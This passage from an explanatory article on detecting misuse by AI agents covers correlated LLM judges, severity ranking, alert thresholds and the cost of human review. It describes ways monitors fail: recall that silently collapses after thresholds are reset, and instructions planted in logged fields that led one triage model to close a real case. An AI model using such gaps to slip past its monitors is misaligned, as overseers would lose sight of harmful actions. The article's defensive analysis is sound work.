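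Using two different models as judges doesn't guarantee independent verdicts either. Abbasi and colleagues measured agreement between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5 when both judged sessions with AlignmentCheck, a prompt for checking whether each call serves the user's request. Cohen's kappa was 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two good judges agree partly because both are right, but if their errors were unrelated, their published error rates would give a kappa of about 0.36 on one benchmark and 0.44 on the other. The models therefore probably make many of the same mistakes. Running one model twice can add no information. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a repeated run at the most predictable setting gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts.

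Adding another signal can make detection worse. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, adding a fourth measure to a detector lowered its recall by 4.7 percentage points on one kind of abnormal activity and 3.6 on another, with the false-positive rate held at 5%.

Signals from separately recorded sources, such as the agent transcripts and operating-system records that King and colleagues compared, are more promising. However, the researchers counted a session as malicious only if the attack's effect matched a signature in the recorded evidence, so their scores don't measure how many attacks leave no trace in either source. The debugging session would also produce unusual activity in both. Two signals, such as a high call count and a recipient who isn't on the customer's ticket, work best together if different kinds of harmless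 work set them off.

Snowflake also plans to add signals from OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) explains that this system looks for misuse across related requests and reports the type of activity without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. It could catch patterns that Snowflake's detector misses. But it analyses prompts and responses from the same work, so a legitimate security test could easily set off both systems.

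### Ranking by harm and separate baselines

An operator who can't review every alert can start with those that would be the most serious if real. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a severity scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Multiplying an alert's severity by the chance that it is real gives its priority. An alert with severity 7 and a 5% chance of being real would come before one with severity 1 and a 20% chance.

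Authorised security work tends to involve high-scoring actions, so this ranking could put many of Snowflake's false alarms at the top. It can also rank early signs of an attack too low, since looking up one harmless-seeming file gets a low score. Databricks, a data company, reports that after it automated the review of low-severity alerts, their true-positive rate was ten times that of its high- and medium-severity escalations. This is a vendor's claim about its own system, and the filtering may account for much of the difference, but it suggests that a low severity label is a poor reason to ignore an alert.

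Separate baselines for each task make unusual sessions easier to spot, but they don't reduce the number of alerts if the operator sets each alert threshold at the 99th percentile. Flagging one percent of support sessions and one percent of coding sessions still produces about 100 alerts per 10,000 sessions.

Resetting a threshold for a new kind of work can also hide a loss of recall. Abbasi and colleagues applied detectors to sessions with unfamiliar tools and used 200 unlabelled sessions to set new thresholds, aiming for the old number of alerts. With attacks in 2% of sessions, recall fell to between 12% and 27% for the detector that used the order of calls. An operator would see a normal number of alerts while the detector missed most attacks.

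### The cost of human review

If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each session, which is probably too little for long ones, Snowflake's 610 sessions take about 150 hours, or seven hours per confirmed case. The count threshold's 100 daily alerts take 25 hours to review, enough work for at least three full-time reviewers. Reviewing the alerts from the detector with 0.13% precision would take almost 1,800 hours and find nine attacks.

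Some companies have far fewer alerts to review. AINews reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents sent about 1,000 conversations to human reviewers over roughly five months, from tens of millions of trajectories. That is about seven a day, and many came from deliberate tests. At Snowflake's upper limit of 0.2% flagged, ten million trajectories would produce 20,000 alerts. A short queue can mean that the monitor is precise or that it misses many attacks, and finding out which requires reviewing many unflagged sessions. If 10 sessions in 100,000 contain an attack, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none about nine times in ten.

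Willison points out that asking people to approve actions as they happen can cause confirmation fatigue, in which people who have to click "OK" every few steps stop checking what they approve. Automatic blocking avoids this fatigue, but each false alarm interrupts someone's work. If Snowflake had blocked all 610 sessions, it would have stopped 561 legitimate jobs.

Models can do part of the reviewing. Databricks claims that its automated triage saved more than 6,500 analyst hours in 30 days, about a month's work for 40 people. The saving depends on how many of those alerts analysts would otherwise have read. A model that reads logs may also read text written by the attacker. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested this risk by adding instructions to logged fields. When the instructions appeared in every field an attacker could write to, one model closed one real case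 because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none. The paper describes fixed phrases like these as a weak test.

Snowflake requires reviewers to give a reason for each decision, and they can add to the record but not overwrite it. It treats an alert as a reason to investigate, not as a finding of misconduct. These rules protect employees as well as the evidence, since 561 of the 610 alerts concerned people whose work was authorised.
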